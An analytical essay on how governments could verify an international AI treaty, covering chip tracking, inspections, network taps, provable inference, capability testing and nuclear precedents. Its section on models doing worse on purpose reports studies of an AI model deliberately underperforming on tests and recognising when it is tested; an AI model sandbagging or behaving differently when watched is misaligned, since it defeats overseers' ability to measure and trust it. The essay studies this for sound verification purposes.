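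In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace the likely routes, which include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also examined who owns an importer that had bought $4.6 billion worth of chips, enough for roughly 150,000 H100s at 2025 prices.

A treaty should work better than export controls because the Chinese government would have promised to register chips, whereas under export controls it has every reason to welcome smuggled ones. The government could offer an amnesty to companies that declared their smuggled chips. But it could also deliberately leave some chips unregistered, and owners of smuggled chips have already shown that they can buy and run them without appearing in Nvidia's records.

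A chip's location does not show who uses it. According to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*, Chinese companies are renting the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad this year and could be renting 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing. If a treaty counted only the chips on each country's territory, its estimates of how much computing each country can use would therefore be badly wrong. Cloud companies would also have to identify their customers, which would give inspectors a good deal of commercial information.

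### Watching data centres from outside

Each party would declare the location, chips and electricity supply of each of its data centres, much as the parties to START I declared missile sites. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's estimate that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare.

Other governments could then check the declarations from outside. Satellites can see new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared cameras can detect waste heat. The analysts' estimate of 1.5 million smuggled chips comes with an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts of electricity, or about a kilowatt per chip. At that rate:

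- 100,000 chips use 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes;
- 5,000 chips use 5 megawatts, about as much as a factory;
- 16 chips, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, use less than a small office building.

Satellite images and electricity records can reveal a giant computing site and could show that a declared one had closed, but they cannot show whether a building holds AI chips or ordinary servers, or which model the chips are running. This makes them the least intrusive checks, and governments already have the satellites.

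Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because small sites are hard to detect. Developers are also getting better at training one model across many sites, so a treaty that monitored only the largest buildings might miss several smaller ones being used together.

### Sending inspectors

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips, compare the serial numbers with factory records, and leave seals and cameras behind. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin such inspections immediately. Inspections are politically difficult, however, because inspectors would see how a company builds and protects its data centres, and they might see much more at a military site.

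Inspectors could check a random sample of chips at each visit instead of every chip. If 1% of a site's chips were missing and inspectors looked for 300 chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding that at least one was missing. If only one chip in 10,000 were missing, the chance would fall to 3%. To detect the diversion of a few chips from a very large stock, inspectors would therefore need seals and continuous camera monitoring between full counts.

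Chips could also report their own locations. A server in a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow down the location. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, since ordinary networks cause delays, and a switched-off chip does not reply.

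This method reveals only a chip's rough location and doesn't require anyone to enter the building. But Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Current chips probably need better protection before governments could rely on their replies against a rival state, so inspections are the safer choice for now.

### Training or running a model

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let data centres run existing models but not train large new ones, so inspectors who have found a chip still need to know what it is being used for.

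The simplest check is an account of how the chips were used. Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how much computing they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would then assess whether enough computing time was left over for a forbidden run.

A forbidden training run is hard to rule out at a large site because it could use only a small share of the site's computing. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s that are busy 40% of the time, each doing 10^15 operations a second when busy. In 30 days it has 72 million chip-hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 69 million of them, so it would show up plainly in the site's accounts. A run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would need only about 694,000, or slightly less than 1%. A company could therefore explain 99% of its computing truthfully and still have room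 for a forbidden run.

Auditors would also want evidence that the accounts were true. They might guess from a chip's power use whether it was training a model. Scher and Thiergart doubt this would work against a government trying to mislead the auditors, and consider it more promising to restrict the connections between groups of chips. During ordinary training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, while a chip answering questions in text sends out very little. A model with a trillion weights, stored as one byte each, is a terabyte of data. Over a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second, one full update would take about 28 hours.

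Such a limit requires physical changes and monitoring, but auditors never need to see the company's code. It would hinder some lawful services, such as video generation, which sends much more data than text generation does. It would also become less reliable as developers learned to train with less communication.

### Checking the work without reading it

Network taps could provide more precise evidence. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose attaching them to every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The procedure would work roughly as follows:

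1. The taps compute a hash of all the data that passes through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work out the data from it.
2. The auditor receives the hashes, while the company keeps the data.
3. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The company sends that data to a closed facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and repeats the computing.
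5. The facility tells the auditor whether the results agree with the company's account.

If a company claims that its chips were answering questions, rerunning the declared model should produce the same answers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes a similar system in which several different devices would repeat the same work so that auditors could compare the results. Either government might suspect the other of tampering with a chip, and this system would not require them to find one they both trusted.

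Random checks work much better here than for finding a few missing chips, because a large training run involves a vast number of steps. If the facility repeated one piece of work in 10,000 and a company had falsified 50,000 pieces, the chance of finding at least one would be above 99%. But the facility also needs a clear rule for what counts as permitted work, because repeating an unfamiliar program shows that it ran as declared but does not by itself rule out that it was training something.

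Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the cost of the site. Far more data moves between chips inside the building, so taps there would be harder to build and would probably have to cover only a sample at first. Kokotajlo expects verification hardware as a whole to cost less than $10 billion initially and to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

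Engineers have started to test some parts of a verification system. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), the firm is building a pilot that repeats computations on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing is testing other methods on H100 servers, with a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes both failures and successes. Both companies would profit if governments bought such tools, so the published failures are especially useful. One weak part is the memory wipe, which is meant to prove that no hidden model remains on a machine. An early test on a rack reportedly took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped.

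Forecasts of when the tools will be ready differ somewhat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that even under pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Astral Codex Ten estimates one to two years for the system in Plan A. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (December 2026), a survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, found that the tools were still not ready. A treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

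The distinction between training and running a model is also becoming less useful, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that governments may later have to control post-training and use as well.

### Why 99% may not be enough

Suppose the world has AI chips equal to 10 million H100s, and inspectors account for 99% of them. The missing 1% would equal 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, they would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^26 in about 29 days.

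The stock is now larger than that. Epoch AI put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, growing a little over threefold a year. If that growth continued, the world has roughly 50 million now, at the end of 2026. That figure is plausible given that Plan A's scenario assumes about 200 million at the start of 2029, but it could easily be wrong by 10 or 20 million.

| World stock (H100-equivalents) | Share missing | Chips missing | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
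|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 50 million | 1.5% | 750,000 | 56 minutes | 4 days |
| 50 million | 1% | 500,000 | 83 minutes | 6 days |
| 50 million | 0.1% | 50,000 | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 50 million | 0.01% | 5,000 | 6 days | 19 months |

The second row uses the share that Plan A's forecasters expect inspectors to miss. Even at the optimistic end of their range, about 0.1%, the hidden chips would be enough to repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in two months.

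These times assume that the hidden chips could work together efficiently, which may be wrong. Some would be old, and others would belong to people with no connection to a government project. Half a million chips in one place would also use as much electricity as a city. Hidden chips break down, and their owners might not be able to replace them. If a tenth failed each year, only about a third would still work after ten years.

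Developing a dangerous AI would also take a covert project more than one large training run. In Plan A's scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the open projects use about 100 million for research. This gap is the main reason Plan A's forecasters expect a covert project to need more than a decade. The argument is reasonable if the danger is losing a race, but it is less reassuring for supporters of a universal limit, because the same project could cross 10^24 FLOP in its first few hours.

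### A significant quantity of chips

Nuclear inspectors have worked with absolute quantities for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

The agency also sets a goal for how quickly it detects a diversion, based on how fast someone could turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium. It is three months for plutonium in spent fuel, because a country would have to extract it first, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

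Even accurate measurement is inadequate at large plants, because a small percentage error is a large amount of material. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan has a design capacity of about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If inspectors could measure that flow to within 1%, they would still be uncertain about 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also uses seals, cameras and frequent visits.

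A treaty on AI could define a significant quantity of chips in the same way. If L is the forbidden number of operations, p is how many operations a chip performs per second, u is the share of time it is busy, and T is how long inspectors need to notice a diversion, the quantity is

N = L / (p × u × T).

With p = 10^15 and u = 0.4, this gives:

| Time to detect a diversion | Chips that reach 10^24 FLOP | Chips that reach 10^26 FLOP |
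|---|---|---|
| One week | 4,100 | 410,000 |
| 30 days | 960 | 96,000 |
| One year | 79 | 7,900 |

Inspectors who needed 30 days to detect a loss would thus have to notice 960 chips missing from a stock of 50 million, or about one in 52,000. If they could detect it within a week, they could miss four times as many. Governments also need time to respond, so the deadline for detection would have to be shorter than T.

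The comparison also shows why AI is harder to safeguard. A bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago, but better training methods keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. If that number fell threefold a year, a developer who needs 960 chips today would need about 36 in three years. Removed chips are also harder to detect, because inspectors can find traces of plutonium with a swab but the only trace of a removed chip is an empty slot.

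### Three inspections or seven

Governments still have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the dispute over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the suspicious sites. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year on Soviet territory, but it wanted seven. Soviet officials feared that the inspectors would use the visits to spy.

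If ten of 100 suspicious tremors in a year had been secret tests, three inspections of randomly chosen sites would have had a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have had a 53% chance. Inspectors would have done better than this because they would have picked the most suspicious sites. Even so, neither number of inspections would have guaranteed finding a test, and no calculation could have shown that seven was enough while three was not.

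Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work and how the treaty should be worded, so a compromise on five might not have saved the complete ban. Instead, they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which avoided inspections by leaving out underground tests.

An AI treaty could fail in a similar way. Negotiators might limit giant training runs, which satellites can help find, but leave out small experiments, which would require inspectors in laboratories. Such a treaty would still be useful against an open race, but less so against a covert project whose methods had become efficient.

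### When reassurance exposes secrets

Soviet fears about spying illustrate an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, which Daley applies to AI. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to know whether it is complying. But the same access can expose weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a crisis or a war. When enough access to verify compliance would expose too many of these weaknesses, both sides may prefer to keep arming, even if they would be better off with an agreement they could safely verify.

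The fear that inspections will be used for spying has a precedent. In the 1990s American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government. A list of a country's data centres would help inspectors, but under a scheme like MAIM it would also help a rival choose targets. A record of what a company's chips did might reveal how it trains its models.

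Daley claims that in AI, solving one of these problems can worsen another. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance, and a joint secretariat checks records of chip use. More detailed records would provide more assurance but also reveal more secrets. If the parties removed details to protect those secrets, doubts would remain. Better AI tools could find more violations in the remaining records, but could also infer more that the records were not meant to reveal. Domestic opponents of the agreement could then cite any doubt that was left to demand even more access.

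Electricity records, for example, might today show only that a data centre was busy. If a future model could use them to work out the size and design of the system being trained, a company that had safely shared them for years would be giving away secrets. The parties would have to renegotiate what to share, and each might suspect the other of having discovered the method first.

The technical response is to check narrow claims without giving the auditor the evidence. The facility proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would examine the data in private, so the auditor would learn only whether the claim was true. Engineers could also limit how fast information could leave the facility. At 1,000 bits a second, leaking a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years. Leaking a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take only 80 seconds, so the limit would protect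 weights far better than research ideas.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the data, might eventually solve this. Proving a small piece of a model's work can take about a million times as long as doing it. If auditors asked for proof of only one piece in a billion, the added computing would be about 0.1%. But in a long conversation, the proof may have to cover everything the model has read so far, which could multiply the added computing by thousands. The proofs also depend on complicated code, and mistakes in similar systems have let people prove false statements.

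Plan A's public research would leave companies with fewer secrets to protect. But the companies and their governments would have to give up those secrets first, and military projects would probably be the last to do so.

These replies weaken Daley's claim where the chips are in known places and the parties agree on a narrow question. They help much less with finding hidden chips, because proofs about a declared data centre cannot show that a military base has no chips. Inspectors may have to enter the base to find out. The conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe is therefore likely to remain strongest at the sites where a government would have the most reason to hide a project.

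### How much certainty each aim needs

Daley's agreement would be the easiest to verify because it aims only at early warning. Both countries would keep developing AI, but each would learn of the other's large training runs before they could come as a surprise. A government that wanted to detect a run of 10^27 FLOP within 90 days could lose track of about 320,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of the present stock, before a hidden run of that size became possible. Current methods might come close to tracking chips that accurately. Daley notes, however, that a leader who expected a small advantage to become permanent would have little reason to give any warning.

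To keep developers roughly level, inspectors need to know how the hidden stock of chips compares with the open one. A covert project with 500,000 chips would be a serious rival if the open projects had only a million. Inspectors also have to account for stolen research and better methods, which could help a covert project get more out of its chips. The open projects' advantage in chips offers less protection once they pause. Plan A's forecasters hope to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, thanks to lie detectors and more private verification methods.

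A ban on superintelligence needs near-complete detection, and counting chips alone is unlikely to provide it. Other evidence could help, including satellite images, electricity records and whistleblowers. If six independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a project, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. The methods would not be fully independent, since a small project in a closed military site could avoid several of them at once. The parties might also reduce the total number of chips, so that the same percentage error in the count would hide fewer chips and be less dangerous.

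Panda includes avoiding worst-case thinking and planning among the lessons of nuclear verification, and proposes exchanges between verification experts. Worst-case thinking is easier to avoid when verification is meant to give early warning than when it supports a ban that must not fail even once. But the strictest ban would simplify one part of the inspectors' work, because they can confirm from the electricity meter that a data centre is switched off, without learning anything about its owner's models. A treaty that lets the data centre keep serving customers takes much less away from the public, but inspectors then have to prove what the chips are doing while they run.

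## Verifying models

Even with a complete and accurate record of what every AI chip had done, inspectors would not know how good a model is at AI research, whether the company that trained it keeps a stronger version for its own staff, or where all the copies of the weights are. The record might show only that the company trained the model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP in the spring and has run it for customers ever since.

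### Why weights are harder to guard than plutonium

Nobody can copy plutonium, so nuclear inspectors can track it like warehouse stock. They add what has arrived at a plant to what was already there, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they find. If someone steals enough, the totals no longer match. Plutonium is also radioactive, and processing it usually leaves traces.

With good records, inspectors can even reconstruct a secret programme after it has ended. In 1993 South Africa announced that it had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart. IAEA inspectors compared years of operating records from its enrichment plant with the uranium that remained, and found the two consistent. South Africa's cooperation helped, and so did the fact that enriched uranium doesn't disappear when a programme ends.

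Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could recognise an exact copy by its hash, but a thief could change the hash by altering a few weights very slightly, and the model would work as before. A stored copy also emits nothing that a detector could pick up.

Scher and Thiergart see promise in combining close monitoring of a data centre with security strong enough to keep model weights from leaving it. This could work for a model that inspectors had followed since its training began. If training began before the inspectors arrived, they would have to take the owner's word that no copy had already left.

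Scher and Thiergart also suggest building models that refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. In 2024 they thought a few years of research could probably achieve this for the models of the time. A covert project would then get less help from ordinary models. But anyone who holds the weights can try to train the model to stop refusing, so this safeguard would work best on models that people can use only through a secure service.

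### What each aim would have to prove

Verifying a ban requires evidence that no model above the line exists anywhere. A test can show that a particular model is above the line, but testing declared models cannot rule out an undeclared one. Inspectors would have to rely on indirect evidence. They could check that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few to train a forbidden model, ask employees whether they have heard of one, and see whether a company's researchers really work with the models it has declared.

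The members of a shared project need to know that they are using the system the project built, and that no partner is keeping a better one. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that can show which model produced a reply. The owner publishes a fingerprint of the weights, and each reply comes with a cryptographic proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists checking agreements to pace AI development as a possible use.

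*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on a 400-billion-parameter open model from Meta. Using one H100 chip, FlashProve produced proofs for about 110 tokens (pieces of text) a second. This took roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally, far less than the million-fold overhead of some other proofs. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Ana Maria Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

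At that speed, random checks would take little computing power. If a service produced a trillion tokens a day and inspectors demanded proof for one in 10,000, about 11 H100s could produce the proofs. A larger model would need more chips. The developers also do not promise that their paper, their formal proofs and the code that runs all match exactly, so a government would want its own experts to compare them.

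A model's owner could prove that a reply came from that model and still have a stronger one. If every chip in the shared project had to prove that it was running an approved model, a partner could not secretly run a stronger one there, but it could still run one on unmonitored chips.

Rivals who agree to keep their AI capabilities equal need a measure of the gap that both trust. Today's measures can give conflicting results for a single company. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarks show capability improving faster starting with its Mythos models, whereas Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

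Measuring the gap between two models is also harder than measuring either one. Suppose tests can place each model to within about two months of progress, with independent errors. The typical error in the gap is then √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 months, so a measured lead of three months could really be six months or nothing. If one team tested both models in the same way, many of the errors would cancel. If the two measurements shared 80% of their error variance, the typical error in the gap would fall to about 1.3 months.

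Companies may resist such an arrangement. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes discussions about barring evaluators from working inside two AI companies at once, because they might carry secrets to a rival. Separate teams could still use the same tests, but they would need to agree on how hard to test each model.

### Ability tests as evidence

Scher and Thiergart write that a test can count as treaty evidence only if inspectors know they have the right model, the process is secure for both sides, and the test works. A trusted execution environment could help with the first two conditions. This is a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. It could confirm that the model under test has the same weights as the one in use, but existing chips may not be secure enough against a hostile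 government.

Whether the test works depends partly on the tools that come with the model. In 2024 researchers at Princeton tried GPT-4 Turbo on about 2,300 real software problems. It solved 1.3% when they gave it relevant files and asked for a correction, and 12.5% when they let it search, edit and run the code itself. An inspector who used only the simpler method would have missed most of the problems the model could solve.

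Test results also depend on how much reasoning effort a model uses. For an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested the models' capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to find an upper bound, but tested everyday safety at the lowest settings, which most people use. A treaty would have to specify maximum effort, and even that gives an upper bound only for the tools and methods available at the time of the test.

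Developers can also improve a model after it has passed its tests. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed methods such as fine-tuning and giving models tools. Most improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so a treaty might have to prohibit a model that still seemed a year short of the forbidden level. It would also need to require new tests whenever better methods appeared.

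People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when they have good evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the report and a good deal of other internal data, so the disagreement did not come simply from a lack of access.

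*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research. Publicly, Anthropic reported a considerable speedup, though less than twofold. Privately, its central estimate was just under twofold, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. By that figure, Anthropic would be 1.5% below a treaty limit set at a twofold speedup, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely.

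The evidence was even weaker earlier in the year. Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to judge that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of entry-level researchers. A rival government would be unlikely to accept such a survey as proof.

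### When a model does worse on purpose

A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform differently because of the consequences of the result. In 2024 Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems and documents to read. When the documents warned that developers would remove the model's arithmetic skills if it scored above 50%, its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. Apollo had also given the model a goal that required mathematics, so the experiment shows that a model can underperform to avoid losing a skill, but doesn't measure how often it would.

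In another experiment, from 2025, models had to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts drawn from 61 collections. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. So an inspector should expect a capable model to recognise many tests, though recognising a test does not necessarily change how the model behaves.

A government could hide a model's ability by training the model to fail tests, even if the model would not do so on its own. In a 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Asking questions and reading the answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one.

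Further training worked better, and a single correct example was enough to restore the hidden abilities. Training sometimes also improved models whose abilities had not been hidden, which made it a poor way to detect concealment. That matters less for verifying a limit on ability, because inspectors want to know what a model can do after someone has tried hard to improve it, whatever the reason for its low score. They would need the right to train a copy of the model, which is much deeper access than asking it a list of questions.

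### Open weights and distillation

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone may have a copy, so inspectors no longer have to track where the copies are. They can also easily test the model. The remaining question is how soon an open model will match the capabilities of today's best closed models.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind the best released models depend on the method. Epoch AI estimated a lag of about a year in late 2024 and, using an index that combines many benchmarks, an average of about three months in October 2025. Neither estimate included models that companies had not released, so open models were further behind the best that existed.

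For a government, the lag between closed and open models is roughly the time between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first open one, which nobody can recall once it is released. If the lag is three months, an agreement that takes a year to amend will be too slow. Under a halt, the best closed models would stop improving, but open ones could keep catching up unless the parties also restricted what people may publish.

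Distillation shortens the lag, even if a developer publishes nothing. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily have. A developer has to find patterns across many accounts to notice such a campaign, and a treaty inspector would need the same account records, which would raise privacy problems.

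The consequences of distillation depend on the aim of the agreement. In a shared project, a member with ordinary access to the common model could use its answers to train a private one. If the aim is to keep rivals level, distillation helps those who are behind, so the parties might allow it. But a student model may do well mainly on the kinds of task it copied, and tests limited to those tasks would make the rivals look more equal than they are. Under a ban, distillation could transfer a teacher model's dangerous abilities to weights that no inspector has seen.

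### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators used to work mostly from outside AI companies, with whatever the companies chose to give them. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised to let some evaluators work inside. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said these evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Reuters reported the following month that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets.

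Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but none exists yet. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that there are no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

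A closer model for a treaty came on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compares the researchers to the examiners regulators station in large banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can remove information in a few fixed categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

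These are better terms than METR had before. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the internal August report they were assessing. Anthropic could have blocked their review, but it neither blocked nor redacted it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

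OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access, because each team sees only what its assignment requires. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

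### What an international inspector would need

Both companies invited their evaluators, and want people to believe the results. A treaty inspector would have to plan for a government that is trying to deceive, which calls for stronger powers:

- **Choice of what to examine.** METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run. A hidden model would probably come from a run that nobody offered for inspection.
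- **Use of what employees say.** The earliest sign of a withheld model might be a remark from someone who had used it. An inspector could not let the accused party decide whether to confirm it.
- **Entry to government laboratories.** Evaluators at a company cannot see a military project elsewhere, even one that uses a copy of the company's weights.
- **Secure funding and tenure.** A state should not be able to end an inspection by cancelling a contract or withholding a fee.

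Secrecy would be harder to settle. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might speed up other developers, and under a treaty those developers' government would read the report. Inspectors could see everything and report only a verdict, but the public reaction to a mostly redacted assessment suggests that a rival state would want more. If it insisted on having its own nationals on the team, they would see the secrets. Long bans on inspectors working for any AI developer might reduce the risk but also drive away people with the necessary skills.

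A more basic problem, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that AI companies seldom make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and the methods for measuring whether a model might escape control are immature. Cotra therefore worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims by developers. It warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

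A treaty could make some claims easier to check by requiring each party to register every model above an agreed size, every saved version and every site that held the weights. Inspectors still could not prove that the register was complete. But an unlisted copy would itself be a violation, much as any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would have been under the 1946 plan. Inspectors would need to find only one such copy, and would not have to show that the model was dangerous.

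## Bringing states in and answering violations

Inspectors can enter a data centre only if its government lets them in, and finding a violation achieves little unless other governments respond. Before joining an agreement, a government will therefore want to know what it would gain, what it would give up, and what the other members would do if a member cheated.

### What each state gains and loses

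The United States leads in AI, China is its closest rival, and most other states have no frontier developer. What each state would gain and give up by joining an agreement depends on whether the agreement aims to prevent a monopoly on advanced AI or to prevent anyone from developing it.

| | Preventing a monopoly | Preventing the capability |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | Gains insurance against a rival's monopoly, but loses its own chance of sole control | Gains safety from its own developers' mistakes, but loses the lead it might have built and some of its industry's income |
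| The closest rival | Gains near-equality, but loses secrecy and any hope of winning outright | Gains assurance that the leader will not pull away, but loses its chance to catch up |
| Other states | Gain a share only if the holders offer one, and still face several foreign powers with the capability | Gain protection from both dangers, but lose what more advanced AI might have done for them |

An American government that was sure it would win the race and could control what it built would have little reason to sign an agreement. Non-monopolisation would look attractive if it doubted that it would win, while prevention would look better if it doubted that it could control the result.

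China would usually do better under an agreement that keeps rivals level than under a ban, which would preserve the American advantage in existing models. A Chinese government that expected to lose the race might still accept a ban, because being permanently behind is better than being dominated.

A country such as Brazil would not win the AI race anyway, so under a ban it would give up only the benefits of models that nobody has built yet. A system that escaped from a laboratory in California would also endanger Brazil as much as California. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. The coalition could offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions on states that refused to join. But Brazil would have no vote on the rules, and many countries have resented a similar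 arrangement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970. Its text, which the United Nations disarmament office publishes as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, sets out an exchange:

- States with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them to anyone, or to help a state without them to make them.
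- The other members promise not to make or acquire them.
- Those other members accept international inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material.
- All members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others develop it promise to do so.
- All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no date for disarmament. It also divides its members into two classes, and only those without nuclear weapons must accept inspections. The division is permanent because a state counts as nuclear-armed only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, as the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons, and it has stayed out, along with Pakistan and Israel.

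Despite this inequality, about 190 states have joined the treaty. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The treaty was not the only cause, since West Germany, Japan and South Korea were under American military protection, and American pressure helped end weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Ukraine's experience may also discourage other states from giving up weapons, because Russia promised in 1994 to respect its borders and seized Crimea twenty years later.

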